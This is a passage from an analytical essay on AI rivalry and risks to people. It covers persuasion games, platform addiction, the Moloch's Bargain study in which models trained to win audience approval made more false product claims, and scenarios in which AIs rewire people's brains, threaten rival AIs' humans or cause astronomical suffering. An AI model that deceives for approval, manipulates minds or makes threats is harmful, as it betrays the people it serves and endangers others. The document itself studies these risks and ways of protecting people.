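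Competition can even leave people less informed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows this with an example of two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either let consumers find out whether its drug would work for them or reveal nothing.

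| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | both sell to 25% of consumers | Company 1 sells to 40%, Company 2 to 20% |
| Company 1 reveals the facts | Company 1 sells to 20%, Company 2 to 40% | both sell to 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its competitor does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their total sales, both would reveal the facts. The result changes if each company can also reveal the facts about its competitor's drug, because each then gains by doing so. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if each competitor could provide as much information alone as all of them could together, competition can't leave people less informed than collusion, whatever the competitors want.

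Two AIs that could inspect each other's work might therefore keep people well informed about both. But the theorem assumes that the worst a competitor can do is stay silent, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that could bury its rival's warnings under millions of its own messages.

Checking what competitors say also takes time. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that compares offers from several platforms for a user. Platforms can exaggerate, and the assistant learns the truth only about offers the user accepts. If it keeps no record of past exaggeration, then in one possible equilibrium every platform exaggerates as much as it can, and the assistant is left choosing at random.

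Keeping a record helps, but with more platforms the assistant may need more experience before the user benefits. Suppose a user's present platform is worth 0.5, one of 19 new platforms is worth 1, the other 18 are worth nothing, and all of them claim to be worth 1. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound that limits the user's average over the first ten choices to at most 0.15, compared with 0.5 for staying put. In a simulation based on Amazon data, users whose assistant kept a record still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

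*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition for attention between platforms that can make their services more addictive. A more addictive service makes people less willing to join, but those who do join spend more time on it. When people have time to spare, competition makes platforms less addictive, because a user can easily refuse to join the worst one. When people's time is full, a platform can gain time only by taking it from its competitors, so competition makes all of them more addictive. Limiting how long people can use the platforms or letting platforms charge for access instead of earning money from attention may reduce the harm.

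Two engagement AIs might start in the first situation and end up in the second. While people still had free hours, each AI would have a reason to be pleasant company. Once the AIs had filled all 16 waking hours, each could gain conversation time only by taking it from the other.

Companies that depend on people's attention have already been sued over how they try to keep it. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jurors concluded that Meta and Google had deliberately built addictive services, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let the verdict stand in June. The case doesn't show that competition led the companies to design their services that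 way.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides some evidence about language models. The researchers had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, asked a simulated audience to choose between pairs of messages, and trained the models on the winners. Training made the models more successful. It also increased harmful content, such as false claims about products, in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had been told to be truthful. The rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

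Some rates stayed low, and neither model misrepresented products in more than 3% of its pitches. El and Zou also didn't compare these models with ones trained to please an audience without competing, so the experiment is better evidence about seeking people's approval than about rivalry.

In all these models, people can at least choose whom to listen to. But an AI that can produce approval directly doesn't need to earn it. Suppose serving someone well enough to keep their approval takes one unit of resources a year, while rewiring their brain takes five units once. After five years, rewiring takes fewer resources. The rewired person also can't leave for a better AI. A rival that would prefer to earn approval could lose its own people to rewiring, so it might have to isolate them or alter their minds first.

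### Could people be worse off than dead?

In the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the computer scientist Wei Dai questioned whether an AI's concern for people would be good for them. Dai asked why an AI that might devote a trillionth of its resources to what weak creatures want might not devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer or exercising arbitrary power over others. Dai added that, from a purely selfish point of view, it might be preferable to be killed and hope that copies of Dai survived elsewhere in the multiverse, but admitted to being very confused about how to think about this.

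Christiano had written at length about kindness as a reason an AI might spare people, though he allowed that an AI could also care about them in ways that conflicted with their own wishes. Dai worried that this might lead readers who heard of a 50% chance of death to imagine that the other 50% consisted of long and happy lives. They might then prefer that gamble to holding AI back indefinitely and probably dying of old age. Christiano thought a 50% chance of death was alarming enough, and that figure already included cases in which AIs cared a little about people but failed to coordinate on sparing them. He also doubted that misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

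Christiano expected training to favour spite far less than human evolution did, because hurting others brings an AI no obvious benefit during training. He thought that if AIs made threats, they would probably do so to achieve some other goal, not from a learned instinct. Dai suggested that spite might develop if developers trained AIs together to make them more competitive in the real world. He also suggested that it might develop if they tried to teach an AI morality, such as a sense of fairness or justice, presumably because a sense of justice can include a wish to punish.

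Christiano's argument is fairly convincing for an AI trained only on people's ratings, since few raters would reward it for hurting anyone. It is weaker for AIs trained against each other, because a reputation for retaliating can be useful in repeated contests. But rivalry could be terrible for people even if no AI were spiteful, because an AI that had bound itself to carry out a threat would do so whether or not it wanted anyone to suffer.

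People could also suffer without anyone intending it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes intentional harm from severe suffering that is a side effect of pursuing some large-scale goal. Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes how such side effects might follow from getting an AI's values almost right. In one example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, whereas an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have no such reason to create minds.

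In Tomasik's more extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, V, but an error reverses the sign, so it maximises −V. The more accurately people have described what they care about, the worse the result. Tomasik compares this to an email reply sent during Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which did harm that gibberish would not have done. A member of the campaign's IT staff called a hackers' message "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

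Sign errors may be among the easier mistakes to prevent. A commenter on *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* points out that people already know about them and look for them. The commenter was more worried about human-like minds, such as uploaded brains that had evolved under harsh selection.

Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are the worst kind of failure overall. An AI with nearly human values might know to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maker would be willing to simulate people in unbearable pain if that were useful. Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to be close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, zero if alignment is perfect, and highest somewhere in between. Nobody knows whether current research is before or past that peak.

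Rivalry between misaligned AIs could put people in more danger. Two AIs that narrowly missed human values in different ways would probably both care about people everywhere, so each might object to how the people under the other's control lived, and each could threaten those people. An AI with a reversed sign in its goal, which would want the opposite of what humans value, would be especially dangerous because it would want to carry out its threats anyway. Its rival would have no reason to think it was bluffing.

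### What might protect people

On these arguments, people would be safer if each AI cared only about its own users. Such an AI would lose nothing if its rival's people suffered, so nobody could pressure it by threatening them. It would also have no reason to kill them to stop its rival from controlling them. But a rival could still threaten the AI's own users, and people who used neither AI would have no protector. An AI that wanted more users might also take them from its rival by force. Training an AI on users' ratings also wouldn't teach it to care only about its own users.

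Refusing to give in to threats would also help, by discouraging AIs from making them. If the engagement AI in the earlier example knew that its rival would never give in, it would expect to lose 1 point by making and carrying out a threat, so it would have no reason to commit to one. But the engagement AI has to know about the refusal and believe it before committing itself. Otherwise, people will suffer while both AIs keep their word. It may also be hard to say what counts as a threat. An AI that demands 60% of the people and will otherwise go to war could call this ordinary bargaining, and a rival that refused every such demand might never reach a settlement.

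Forethought also cites Tobias Baumann's 2018 proposal for deflecting threats with surrogate goals. Developers would make an AI also care about something harmless, such as whether anyone builds a particular kind of metal sphere, as much as it cares about the harm a rival might threaten. The rival could then threaten to build spheres instead of threatening to hurt people, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The AI would have to give in to threats about spheres as readily as to threats about people, or its rival would go back to threatening people. It would also have to keep caring about spheres after it understood why its developers gave it that goal.

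Developers could also focus on avoiding the worst outcomes. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, recommends identifying the futures people least want and steering AI away from them, since this might be much easier than getting everything right. Tomasik similarly favours research on keeping an AI's goals well away from the worst possible ones, so that a small mistake can't produce them. One way might be to give the AI no detailed description of what people most fear, but it might then fail to notice when it was causing the suffering its developers wanted to prevent.
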